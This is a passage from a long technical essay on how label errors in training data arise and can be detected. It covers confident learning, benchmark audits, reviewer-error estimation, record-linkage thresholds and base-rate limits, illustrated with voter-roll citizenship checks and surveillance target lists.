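The method assumes that errors depend only on an example's true class. Leopards may be mislabeled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but every leopard must have the same chance of being mislabeled as a jaguar. Feature-dependent contamination violates this assumption. In the two-profile example, suppose the classifier predicts exactly the share of each group that has a positive label. If the 30 wrong labels all come from B, the average prediction among the 100 labeled people is about 3.5%, which becomes the threshold for "member". The prediction for people in B is 6.1%, which is above that threshold.

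| | 30 labels wrong at random | 30 labels wrong, all from B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels flagged as errors | 43, of which 30 are wrong | 13, none of them wrong |
| Unlabeled people suggested as missed members | 1,944 in A, 38% of them members | 469 in B, 2% of them members |

When the errors are random, confident learning finds every wrong label but also flags 13 correct ones. When the errors are concentrated in profile B, it misses all 30 wrong labels and flags only true members who fit neither profile. Changing the labels as it suggests would remove those members and add the rest of profile B.

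RVL-CDIP has a similar problem. Some of its scans show only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test data. Of those pages, 43 had that label, so comparing predictions with labels would not flag them. It would flag the other 11, and changing their labels to match the predictions would make them "advertisement" too.

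Larson and Leach also used the full review to measure how much confident learning misses. They applied it to the 40,000 test pages using 11 models. The review had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or uncertain, while confident learning estimated 2% to 6%. The pages it flagged included between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels, and it found the fewest when using the model that best predicted the original labels. A simpler rule, which flags every page whose predicted category differs from its label, found 23.5% to 38.4%. Larson and Leach attribute the poor results to errors that recur in the same direction throughout the collection, so the models learn them as if they were correct.

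Their count is open to dispute, because the students knew each page's assigned category and the auditors describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear. Confident learning was also far better than checking pages at random, as 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had wrong or uncertain labels. It is a good way to decide which labels to check first, but flagging only a few pages is poor evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

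*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten widely used data sets, and had five online workers judge each flagged example it checked. The workers confirmed 51% of these flags on average, which implied an error rate of 3.3%. This audit also left the unflagged examples unchecked, so the paper gives that rate as a minimum. Its estimate for ImageNet was 5.8%, about half the lower of the two rates found by full relabeling. Larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, so a better model will not necessarily be better at detecting label errors.

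### Newer detectors

Most later methods still compare labels with the predictions of a model trained on them. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) notes that training on noisy labels distorts the model's confidence and therefore the estimated error rates. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that no single detector works reliably across data sets and types of error, and proposes combining several with weights suited to the data. However, combining detectors won't reveal errors that all of their models have learned.

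Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong labels without training on them. They collected answers from 114 existing models to about 21,000 multiple-choice questions and estimated each model's general ability. On a sound question, more capable models match the official answer more often, so if they match it less often, that answer is probably wrong. The method scores each question by comparing a curve on which the most capable models always match the official answer with one on which they never do. Of the 200 questions with the most suspicious scores, 95% had a wrong official answer.

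A language model decided which answers were actually wrong after comparing the judgments of several strong models. The 95% therefore measures agreement among models, and if they all share a misconception, the audit could miss an error or flag a correct answer as wrong. The audit is also less reliable if the models have already seen the labels. One model in the study agreed with the detected errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that its training data included some of the same data.

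Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to mechanical labeling rules. In some questions, the official best answer met a formal requirement, such as a word limit, while the rejected answer served the request better. Other questions contained mistakes carried over from older collections.

### Recent audits of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and its answer key is a set of labels. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of 69,168 benchmark questions that removed 5.3% of them. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one. The audit examined only questions where at least one strong model's answer differed from the key, so it could not find wrong answers in the key that all the models had also given.

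*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Mathematics had the lowest rate, 13.2%, and safety and alignment the highest, 42.2%. An automated system identified these problems, which include unclear instructions and faulty test environments as well as wrong answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, is a prominent recent case. The labeling rule is whether an AI system's solution passes the program's existing tests and new ones written for the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details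 that a correct solution did not need, such as a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. The news site The Decoder reported the figure as at least 59.4%, but that is the share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. A strong model had often failed those tasks, so they were the most likely to have faulty tests. Some of the other 362 may also be flawed, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled a detail that was missing from the task but present in the software's release notes.

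An audit can miss many errors even when the reviewers are careful. Three experts reviewed every problem to remove unfair tests before OpenAI first released the set in 2024.

### Estimating the reviewers' own errors

Auditors often have no answers known to be correct against which to check their reviewers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed this problem in medical records, showing how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos, describes the steps. The method first estimates the right label for each case from the reviewers' votes. It then calculates how often each reviewer departs from those estimates, and estimates the labels again, giving more weight to the reliable reviewers. This repeats until the results settle.

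A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, for members and outsiders alike, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

share of cases on which they agree = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Two reviewers provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to work out how accurate each of them is. Three reviewers provide three rates, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies. If reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of cases, and reviewer 3 agrees with each of them on 74%, then the first two are right 90% of the time and the third 80%, assuming that all three do better than chance.

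*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from only two language models, but used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. With so few labelers, the result depends heavily on outside information such as those human labels.

The method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and that their error rates may depend on a case's true class but not on its other features. *Snorkel* (2017) states both assumptions when it applies the method to automatic labeling rules. Both fail if some cases mislead everyone. Suppose 30 of every 100 cases are outsiders from profile B, and all three reviewers count such people as members. If the reviewers otherwise make the same independent slips as before, they will agree as often as before, and the method will again rate the first reviewer 90% accurate, even though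 that reviewer is right only 66% of the time under the strict definition.

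## What does changing the linkage threshold reveal?

When labels come from matching two files, a developer can look for harmful errors by moving the linkage threshold, the match weight above which a program treats two records as one person. Lowering the threshold lets in more false matches, and raising it removes them. If the people a classifier ranks highest change with the threshold, the false matches may share features that the classifier has learned.

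### Retraining at several thresholds

The procedure has four steps.

1. Link the files at several thresholds and keep the labels from each.
2. Estimate the share of false links at each threshold.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on each set of labels.
4. Compare the people who rank highest.

This use of the threshold is an inference from the theory of label errors. Published threshold studies generally rerun a statistical analysis rather than retrain a classifier. In *Simultaneous Record Linkage and Causal Inference with Propensity Score Subclassification*, Wortman and Reiter (2017) use a similar method to estimate the effect of a treatment from linked files. They start with the links they are sure of and add weaker ones step by step, each time calculating a criterion that should rise when false links come in.

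The earlier example of two files shows what retraining could reveal. One file is a list of 10,000 people, the other holds the features of 1,000,000 people, and 100 people are in both. Suppose 80 of those 100 fit profile A, which describes 2,000 people in the large file. The large file also includes 5,000 people who are not on the list and come from a community where a few surnames are very common. A threshold of 30 accepts only pairs that agree on surname, first name and birth date. A threshold of 20 also accepts pairs with different first names.

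| Threshold | Correct links | False links | Share of profile A labeled | Share of community labeled, if errors are random | Share of community labeled, if it gets three-quarters of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87.5 | 2 | 3.5% | 0.0002% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 92 | 400 | 3.7% | 0.04% | 6% |

If the errors are random, profile A ranks first at both thresholds, even though false links rise from 2% of the total at the higher threshold to 81% at the lower one. If three-quarters of the errors fall on the community, the community overtakes profile A at the lower threshold.

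A stable ranking is reassuring only if the share of false links changes a lot between thresholds. Some false matches, such as those between people with the same name and birth date, pass even a strict threshold. If these errors dominate at every threshold, the ranking will be stable but wrong.

A ranking can also change because a higher threshold discards correct links along with false ones, and the people lost with the correct links may have features in common. With few labels, the ranking will shift by chance as well. The developer can measure the chance variation by retraining on random subsets of one set of labels. To separate the effect of losing correct links from the effect of removing false ones, clerks can check a sample of the links that the higher threshold discards.

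### What threshold studies have found

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the labels for a rare class. In *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, Paixão, Harron and colleagues (2017) looked for Brazilian women who had dengue during a pregnancy that ended in stillbirth. They linked 678,999 dengue notifications to 62,373 stillbirth records by the mother's name, age and municipality. For comparison, they assembled 191 hand-checked links. They tried their own program and ReclinkIII, which many Brazilian researchers use, at two thresholds each.

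| Program and threshold | Links | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own program, 21 | 131 | 123 | 8 | 6% |
| Own program, 20 | 193 | 132 | 61 | 32% |
| ReclinkIII, 12 | 125 | 102 | 23 | 18% |
| ReclinkIII, 10 | 788 | 114 | 674 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold of Paixão and colleagues' own program by one point added nine correct links and 53 false ones. They found no clear association between the errors and the mothers' recorded characteristics, but they examined the errors at the stricter threshold, where the eight false links were too few to reveal much of a pattern.

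Even a very accurate linkage can make more errors in some groups than in others. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a program that links English hospital records of mothers and babies, using 72,817 babies whose mothers they knew from another source. Overall, 99.1% of the program's links were correct, but about 6% of the links for twins and other multiple births were false, compared with 0.7% for single births. Babies with false links were also more likely to have a low birthweight. If a developer used the mothers' diagnoses to label the babies, wrong labels would be more common among twins and small babies.

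Harron and colleagues recommend rerunning an analysis at different linkage thresholds. In their own data, they compared thresholds of 20 and 45. Researchers can do this without seeing anyone's name if the organization that linked the files gives them the match weights. The results may be hard to interpret, because false matches and missed matches can shift an estimate in the same direction or in opposite directions.

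Two studies of US death rates show that changing the linkage rule can remove some findings but not others. Lariscy (2011), in *Differential record linkage by Hispanic ethnicity and age*, linked survey respondents to death records. Hispanic adults often appear to have lower death rates than white adults, but among middle-aged respondents this advantage appeared only under some linkage criteria. Lariscy (2017) examined the pattern in which Black Americans have higher death rates than white Americans until old age, when the order reverses. The size of the gap varied with the linkage rule, but the reversal appeared under every rule. Uneven linkage could therefore plausibly explain the Hispanic result, but it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

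In some files, no threshold works well. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, a study in rural Tanzania, found biased results at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, up to 40% of matches were false, which made the association under study look weaker than it was. Raising the threshold led to more missed matches and made the estimates less precise.

### Estimating the share of false links

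Developers usually don't have a set of links they know to be correct. Several methods estimate the share of false links without such a set, but *A case study of recorded linkage* notes that these methods can give different results, so it is worth trying more than one.

**Summing match probabilities.** If a program gives each pair of records a probability P of being a match, the expected number of false links is the sum of 1 − P over the pairs it accepts. The expected number of missed matches is the sum of P over the pairs it rejects. For example, ten links with a probability of 0.9 each should include one false link on average. Both estimates assume that the probabilities are accurate.

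Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, proposed a way to improve match probabilities for Canada's register of voters. Two records of the same person share a birth date 98.77% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for records of two different people. Suppose 10,000 pairs have similar names but different addresses, and 100 of them share a birth date. Chance would produce about one such pair, so about 99 of the 100 are real matches. Block assumes that different people share a birth date only by chance, which is not quite true of people with the same name, who tend to be closer in age than average. Elections Canada had not yet started using the method.

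Resnick accounts for dependence between fields by estimating an adjustment for each pair of fields. The method doesn't require record pairs whose match status is known, but the test used simulated record pairs.

In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) estimate the share of false links by adding invented records to the larger file and counting how many the program links. Every such link is false. They recommend adding invented records equal to 10% of the file's size, so each link to an invented record stands for ten false links to real people. If a program makes 1,000 links to real people and 8 to invented records, about 80 of the 1,000, or 8%, are probably false.

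The invented records must belong to nobody, resemble the real ones in their names, dates and other identifying fields, and be few enough not to disturb the linkage. Robach and colleagues tested the method on an Italian household survey and a US survey of elderly people, both with identifiers that revealed the true links.

| Data and program | True share of false links | Estimate from summed probabilities | Estimate from invented records |
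|---|---|---|---|
| Italian survey, fastLink | 70% | 13% | 64% |
| Italian survey, FlexRL | 42% | 32% | 43% |
| US survey, fastLink | 49% | 35% | 63% |
| US survey, FlexRL | 10% | 29% | 8% |

Summed probabilities gave badly wrong estimates in some cases, most of all for fastLink on the Italian data. The invented records gave closer estimates in all four cases, though only slightly closer for fastLink on the US data. They may do worse where most false links connect relatives, because an invented person has no relatives in the other file.

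Robach and colleagues also used their estimates of the share of false links to choose a stricter threshold. In the US data, they predicted people's frailty in 1994 from their frailty in 1982. The slope was 0.67 with the true links but 0.06 with fastLink's default links, an estimated 63% of which were false. A stricter threshold cut the estimated share to 35% and raised the slope to 0.51. In the Italian data, even the strictest setting left an estimated 65% of fastLink's links false, so they judged that linkage unreliable.

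**Counting links per record.** Suppose the second file covers the whole population and has no duplicates, so every record in the first file has exactly one true partner. A record with no links has missed its partner, and a record with three links has at least two false ones. Blakely and Salmond (2002) model a record's links as the sum of a possible true link, with probability p, and a random number of false ones, with average λ. If the false links follow a Poisson distribution, and records have 1.10 links on average and 4.3% have none, then p must be 0.95 and λ must be 0.15. False links therefore make up 0.15/1.10, or about 14%, of all links.

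This simple version assumes that p and λ are the same for every record, although a record for a Smith will attract more false links than one for a Vijayan. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) takes a later version, which sorts records into classes with different error rates, and extends it to two incomplete files. Unlike most models, it does not require fields to agree independently among different people, which is a major advantage. However, it requires that in one of the two files, a person's chance of being included does not depend on their name or other identifying details. A population register may come close to meeting this requirement, but a list of suspects probably does not, so the register would have to be that file. The program must also judge each pair of records separately, which rules out the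 common practice of allowing each record only one match.

If hospital records show a patient dying and then being admitted a month later, the linkage program may have merged two people's records. In *Identifying Possible False Matches in Anonymized Hospital Administrative Data without Patient Identifiers*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues searched English hospital records for six such contradictions. In one year, they found 433 possible false matches among infants, about 0.1% of all infants, including 324 whose records showed them in two hospitals at once, 69 giving birth, 18 being admitted after death and 17 being born twice.

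Checking for contradictions can miss false matches, because two people's histories can be merged without conflict. Some contradictions also come from mistakes other than linkage errors. Of the 69 infants who had apparently given birth, 25 had a diagnosis that only a mother could have, which suggests a false match. Another 27 had an infant's diagnosis, which suggests that someone entered the wrong code. The check is still useful for showing whom the errors affect. The odds of an apparent double admission were about twice as high for premature infants as for other infants, and about twice as high for Asian infants as for white infants.

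### What a stricter threshold costs

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Researchers who run experiments often accept the missed matches because they regard exact matching, which links only records with identical names and birth dates, as the cautious choice. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020) show in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?* that exact matching can hide real effects.

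They consider trials that test, for instance, whether job training reduces arrests. Researchers link the participants to police files and count anyone with a link as arrested. Let m be the share of arrested participants whose links they miss, and f the share of other participants whom they link to someone else's arrest. If the true arrest rate in a group is y, the measured rate is

(1 − m)y + f(1 − y) = f + (1 − m − f)y.

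Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the first f, so the measured effect is 1 − m − f times the true effect. A missed rate of 20% therefore shrinks the estimated effect as much as a false match rate of 20% does.

In one example, half of the untreated participants are arrested and the program changes that rate by a quarter. With 500 participants and perfect linkage, the trial has a 20% chance of missing the effect. The chance rises to 28% if m and f add up to 10%, and to 39% if they add up to 20%. In the last case, the researchers would need about 750 participants to bring the chance of missing the effect back down to 20%.

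Tahamont and colleagues then compared linkage methods on Oregon court records with known identities. When 40% of the true matches contained a discrepancy such as a typing error, exact matching missed all of those matches and made almost no false ones, for a total error of 40%. A program trained on known matches missed 14.7% and had a false match rate of 0.2%, for a total error of about 15%.

A linkage method that works better for an experiment can work worse for labeling a rare class. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 belong to the class, and the error rates stay the same. Exact matching would label 60 members and fewer than 50 outsiders as positive. The trained program would label 85 members and about 200 outsiders as positive, so 70% of its positive labels would be wrong. In an experiment, random assignment also makes the error rates about equal in the treated and untreated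 groups. The groups that a classifier ranks may have different error rates, so linkage errors can change their order as well as shrink the differences between them.

Missed matches are often more common in some groups than in others. People who move or change their surname are easy to miss, and *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* reports lower match rates in more deprived populations. People whose names are transliterated from another alphabet should also be easy to miss if clerks spell those names differently in each file. In Scotland, researchers matched 94% of census records to a health register, but only 83.1% for people in the "Other" ethnic group, according to *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations*.

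English hospitals have had a similar problem. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the national linkage rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care. The rules are strict, requiring the same sex and birth date, plus further agreement such as the same health service number. They missed 4.1% of true matches and wrongly linked 0.2% of the records that belonged to different patients. After adjustment for age and other factors, the odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. The odds of a false match were also three to four times as high for both groups, though this estimate rests on only 82 patients.

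A stricter threshold can therefore make labels purer but less representative. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of members, but a strict threshold finds 95% of the members in one group and 60% in the other, where spellings vary more. The second group will supply 39% of the correct labels instead of half. A classifier that can tell the groups apart will rank the second too low, even if every label is correct. If the developer treats unlinked people as negatives, this also mislabels the missed members.

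A better linkage method can reduce missed matches without simply accepting weaker evidence. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* added a step based on match weights to the English hospital linkage rules. This step found more of the true matches and reduced bias in the estimated readmission rates for ethnic minorities.

### A correct link to a badly defined list

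Changing the linkage threshold cannot reveal that a list's criteria include the wrong people. A teenager added to a gang database for walking home with his brother may be listed under his correct name, birth date and address. A developer who links the database to school records will label him positive at any threshold, and even a fingerprint match would only confirm that the entry is his.

In the two-profile example, suppose all 30 wrong labels come from profile B because the list's entry rule covers those people. Their links are as strong as those of the other 70, so raising the threshold would remove few of them, and profile B would stay at the top of the ranking. The made-up records might link to nobody, and there might be no impossible histories. The developer could correctly conclude that almost every link is right, even though 30% of the positive labels are wrong.

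## What can base rates rule out?

A list of suspects cannot contain more true members of a group than the group has. If the list is much longer than the group, most of the names must be wrong, and this is clear without checking any of them. The number of people a program searched and how often it makes mistakes can also give a rough count of the errors.

### A ceiling on precision

If M people belong to the target concept and a list has L different names, then

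precision ≤ M / L.

If a list of 1,000 names is meant to identify a group of 200 people, at least 80% of the names are wrong. If the list also misses half the group, 90% of the names are wrong.

In 2013, the Interstate Crosscheck Program announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters." Goel and colleagues estimated that about 33,000 people nationwide voted twice in the 2012 election. Even if all of them were on Crosscheck's list, they would make up only 2.4% of it. But if the target is people with two registrations, the base rate doesn't limit how many of the names could be correct. The same study estimated that about 1.6 million people who voted in 2012 had a second registration in another state, which is more than the number of names on the list.

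The ceiling can also test a claim about accuracy. The Israeli system Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 people at its peak, and intelligence staff reportedly found it 90% accurate. For 90% of those 37,000 people to be fighters, Gaza must have had at least 33,300 fighters. If it had 30,000, the list's precision for fighters could have been at most 81%. This test is rough because the 90% figure comes from a sample the staff checked about two weeks into the war, when the list may have been shorter.

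### False alarms in a large population

The NSA's slides give false alarm rates of 0.18% and 0.008% for two versions of SKYNET, its search for al-Qaeda couriers, at cut-offs that missed half the known couriers. At these rates, the two versions would flag about 99,000 and 4,400 of 55 million phones, nearly all of them wrongly if couriers are rare. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* gives the larger figure as a number of people, but SKYNET scored phones, and one person may have several.

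The analysts measured the rates on random phones, so each rate is strictly the share of all phones that the program would flag. Precision is the number of couriers flagged divided by the total number of phones flagged.

| Courier phones among the 55 million | Courier phones flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
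| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 57% |

Even at the lower rate, most flags would be correct only if there were more than 4,400 courier phones, and the analysts started with seven.

The figure of 4,400 is uncertain. If the analysts used all 100,000 of their random phones for the test, a rate of 0.008% means eight of them scored above the cut-off. With so small a count, the true rate could plausibly produce anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700 flags. The agency may also have used a much higher cut-off. If analysts looked only at the 500 highest-scoring phones, at most 500 flags could have been false.

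The same arithmetic applies to SAVE, the federal service that states use to check voters' citizenship. The Texas Secretary of State announced that it had flagged 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters, or about 0.015%. If SAVE wrongly flagged 0.003% of citizens, it would produce about 540 false flags, a fifth of the list. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that state officials have confirmed nearly 600 of the flagged voters, about 22%, as citizens, so the actual error rate was probably slightly higher than 0.003%.

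Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging such a list. If all 2,724 people had been citizens, SAVE would still have correctly classified more than 99.98% of the citizens on the roll. The official 98% accuracy rate, which comes from manual checks, can't describe a whole voter roll either, because wrongly flagging 2% of citizens would have put about 360,000 Texans on the list.

A similar error rate can make a larger share of flags wrong when the target is rarer. SAVE flagged 137 registered voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, 60 of whom had voting records. According to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026), the county attorney's office investigated those 60 and found that 52 were citizens and eight were noncitizens who had voted. So 87% of the flags it checked were wrong, although those 52 citizens were only 0.002% of the county's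 2.6 million registered voters. Checking only people who had voted likely raised the share of wrong flags, because citizens usually register intending to vote, while a noncitizen whom a clerk registered by mistake may never vote.

A list also can't contain more true members than it has names. When The Texas Tribune and ProPublica investigated SAVE, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported their results. Those states had identified roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, about 0.01% of their registered voters. Correcting the false flags can only lower that number, though it doesn't include any noncitizens SAVE missed.

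### Subtracting coincidences

Some false matches are coincidences, and a statistician can estimate how many to expect. In 2008 Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt made this estimate for New Jersey's 2004 presidential election. They found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and birth date, and wanted to know how many were one person voting twice. Goel and colleagues later improved the method and applied it to the whole country.

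Take all the votes cast under one name by people born in one year. If there are n votes, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let s be the chance that two different people in this group have the same birthday, and let k be the number of people who voted twice. Each double voter creates one pair that is certain to match, and every other pair matches with probability s. The expected number of matching pairs, m, is therefore

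m = k + s × [n(n − 1)/2 − k].

Solving for k gives

k = [m − s × n(n − 1)/2] / (1 − s).

The numerator is the number of matches observed minus the number expected by chance. Summing k over all names and birth years gives the total number of double voters.

Suppose 200 people named John Smith, all born in 1970, appear to have voted. They form 19,900 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance s that a pair shares a birthday is 1/365, so about 54.5 pairs should match by coincidence. If 57 pairs match, the estimate is 2.5 double votes.

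But birthdays are not spread evenly, and any unevenness makes coincidences more common. More American voters were born on weekdays than on weekends, and more in autumn than in other seasons. Some names, such as June, are tied to a time of year. Josefina is common among people born on March 19, its name day. If half the people with a certain name were born in the same 30-day month, s would be about 1/110, more than three times the usual value. For the John Smiths, increasing s by just 5% would raise the expected number of coincidences to about 57.2, leaving no apparent double votes.

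McDonald and Levitt estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice in New Jersey. To get this estimate, they assumed that birthdays were spread evenly within each year and drew birth years from the ages of all voters, whatever their names. But people who share a name tend to be closer in age than voters in general.

These assumptions have a large effect. Goel and colleagues' main national sample had about 104 million votes from 2012, with 763,133 matching pairs. McDonald and Levitt's method would estimate about 200,000 double votes in that sample, while Goel and colleagues estimated 21,724. Most of the difference comes from accounting for changing fashions in names. The rest comes from accounting for uneven birthdays within the year, which lowered the estimate by about a quarter. Goel and colleagues then multiplied their estimate by 1.53, to about 33,000 for the country, because they had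 left out 19.3% of votes and could detect a double vote only if both records were still in the sample.

Those 21,724 double votes are less than 3% of the matching pairs, so a 3% error in the expected number of coincidences could account for all of them. The method recovered the right number in tests on simulated voter files, but those tests could not show whether the real files were accurate.

A 1.3% error rate in the voting records could explain nearly all of the remaining apparent double votes. Wrongly marking 1.3% of the 1.6 million unused second registrations as having voted would create about 20,800 false double votes, close to the 21,724 that were left. At Philadelphia's 1% error rate, about 10,000 double votes would remain nationwide, or one for every 13,000 votes cast. The totals make widespread double voting in 2012 very unlikely, and they are compatible with almost none.

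Goel and colleagues suggest using the same approach to estimate how many people on lists of potential noncitizens are really registered to vote. It works well only if the number of real matches is large compared with the random variation in the number of coincidental ones. In the earlier example of two files with 100 people in common, about 2 pairs of different people agree on both names and birth date. If a linker finds 90 pairs of records that agree on all of these, about 88 are probably real matches. But about 50,000 pairs of different people agree on both names and differ on birth date. That number would typically vary by more than 200 from chance alone, which is too large a variation to detect the two or three real matches that also differ on birth date.

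### Correcting for an imperfect test

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to measure how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate and gave a correction. With base rate b, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share who test positive is

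q = t × b + f × (1 − b).

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

b = (q − f) / (t − f).

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 585 people in a town of 10,000, so q was 5.85%. With t at 90% and f at 5%, the correction gives 0.85/85, or 1%, which is the true base rate.

The correction becomes unreliable when the target is rare, because q and f are then nearly equal and a small error in f can change the estimate greatly. Assuming a false positive rate of 5.5% for the town would lower the estimate to 0.4%, and assuming 6% would make it negative. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative result means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Exact error rates are very hard to obtain in practice, according to software documentation from the Bristol Vaccine Centre.

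Even a good test on thousands of people may not measure the false positive rate, f, precisely enough. In an example from HealthKnowledge, a public health teaching site, an HIV test gives false positives for 10 of 10,000 nuns, a rate of 0.1%. Suppose a survey using this test finds that 0.11% of people test positive. Correcting for false positives then gives a base rate of 0.01%. But with only ten false positives, f could plausibly be as low as 0.05% or as high as 0.18%. If f were 0.05%, the estimated base rate would be six times as high, and if f were 0.18%, the estimate would be negative.

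The target is even rarer on a voter roll. Since SAVE flagged 0.015% of Texas voters, officials would need to know its false positive rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point to get a useful estimate. If they ran 300,000 known citizens through the system and it flagged none of them, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below 0.001%. Those citizens would also have to be typical of the roll, because a test on people born in the United States would reveal little about errors among naturalized citizens.

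### Inflated totals and hidden groups

The ceiling on precision depends on an outside estimate of the group's size, and a loose definition can inflate that estimate too. Texas announced that it had removed 6,500 noncitizens from its voter rolls. The Texas Tribune reported that the state had removed only 581 of them for being noncitizens, while the others had failed to answer a notice. Using 6,500 as the group's size would set the ceiling for a list of noncitizens about 11 times too high. If Gaza had 30,000 fighters and 20,000 civilian government employees, counting both groups as "Hamas operatives" would raise the ceiling on Lavender's list of 37,000 from 81% to 100%. The estimate has to use the strict definition and come from evidence other than the list.

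Official totals can also refer to different groups. After Texas referred 117 people for investigation over possible noncitizen voting, Declare said it would lower the figure in its tracker of noncitizen voting and registration from 2,724 to 117. But the 117 leaves out noncitizens who registered and never voted, whom the tracker also covers. About 2,000 of the 2,724 flagged voters are neither in the group of 117 nor among the nearly 600 confirmed citizens.

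Even accurate totals do not identify the people who are wrongly listed. In the two-profile example, the population has 1,000 members and the list has 100 names, so the ceiling on precision is 100% and rules out nothing. If 30 names are wrong, precision is 70% whether the errors are random or all come from profile B, but the classifier ranks profile B first only in the second case.

If SAVE wrongly flagged 540 of 18 million Texas voters, and all 540 were among one million naturalized citizens, its false positive rate would be 0.003% overall but 0.054% for naturalized citizens, 18 times as high.

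### A poor list can be a good first screen

A list that is mostly wrong can still save a lot of work. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, analysts checking the phones SKYNET flagged at its lower false alarm rate would find one courier for every 88 phones, compared with one in 550,000 if they checked at random. Of the 60 people investigated from the Maricopa County list, 52 were listed in error, but eight were noncitizens who had voted. The Bipartisan Policy Center likewise values SAVE as an initial screen.

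This defense works only if the screen finds most of its targets, because nobody will check the people it doesn't flag. SKYNET's cut-offs missed half the known couriers. Reviewers must also have time to check every flag properly, which is far more realistic for 2,724 voters than for 99,000 phones. They also need better evidence than the screen used. In the HIV example, the Western blot, a more reliable test, was negative for all ten nuns whom the first test had wrongly marked as infected.

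Finally, no one should lose their rights over a flag before the check is complete. Texas's instructions treated a flag as a first screen. Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, wrote that her office urged counties to "use all available sources" to confirm citizenship, according to The Texas Tribune. But counties canceled the registrations of flagged voters who did not answer a notice within 30 days, so a citizen who missed the letter could be removed on the flag alone. The state did not ask its Department of Public Safety to check the names against the department's records until May 2026, months after sending out the list. Christina Adkins, the state elections director, later told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship those records confirmed. She also said that most of SAVE's data agreed with the department's.

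A developer who wants training labels faces the same choice between raw and checked flags. If the population included 100 courier phones, about 99% of SKYNET's 4,400 flags would be wrong, so using them all as positives would be a serious mistake. Careful checking could reduce them to 50 correct labels, but these would cover only couriers whose phone use the program already recognized. A classifier trained on them would have no examples of the 50 couriers SKYNET missed.

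## Can training methods recover the intended class?

Several training methods can undo random label errors if a developer has enough data. But if the mislabeled examples share distinctive features, the labeled data may fit two target concepts equally well. The developer then needs information from outside the labels.

### Correcting the loss

A learning program looks for the function with the lowest average loss, where loss is a penalty that grows as the function's score gets further from the label. Wrong labels distort this average. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) shows how to remove the distortion when we know how often each class is mislabeled.

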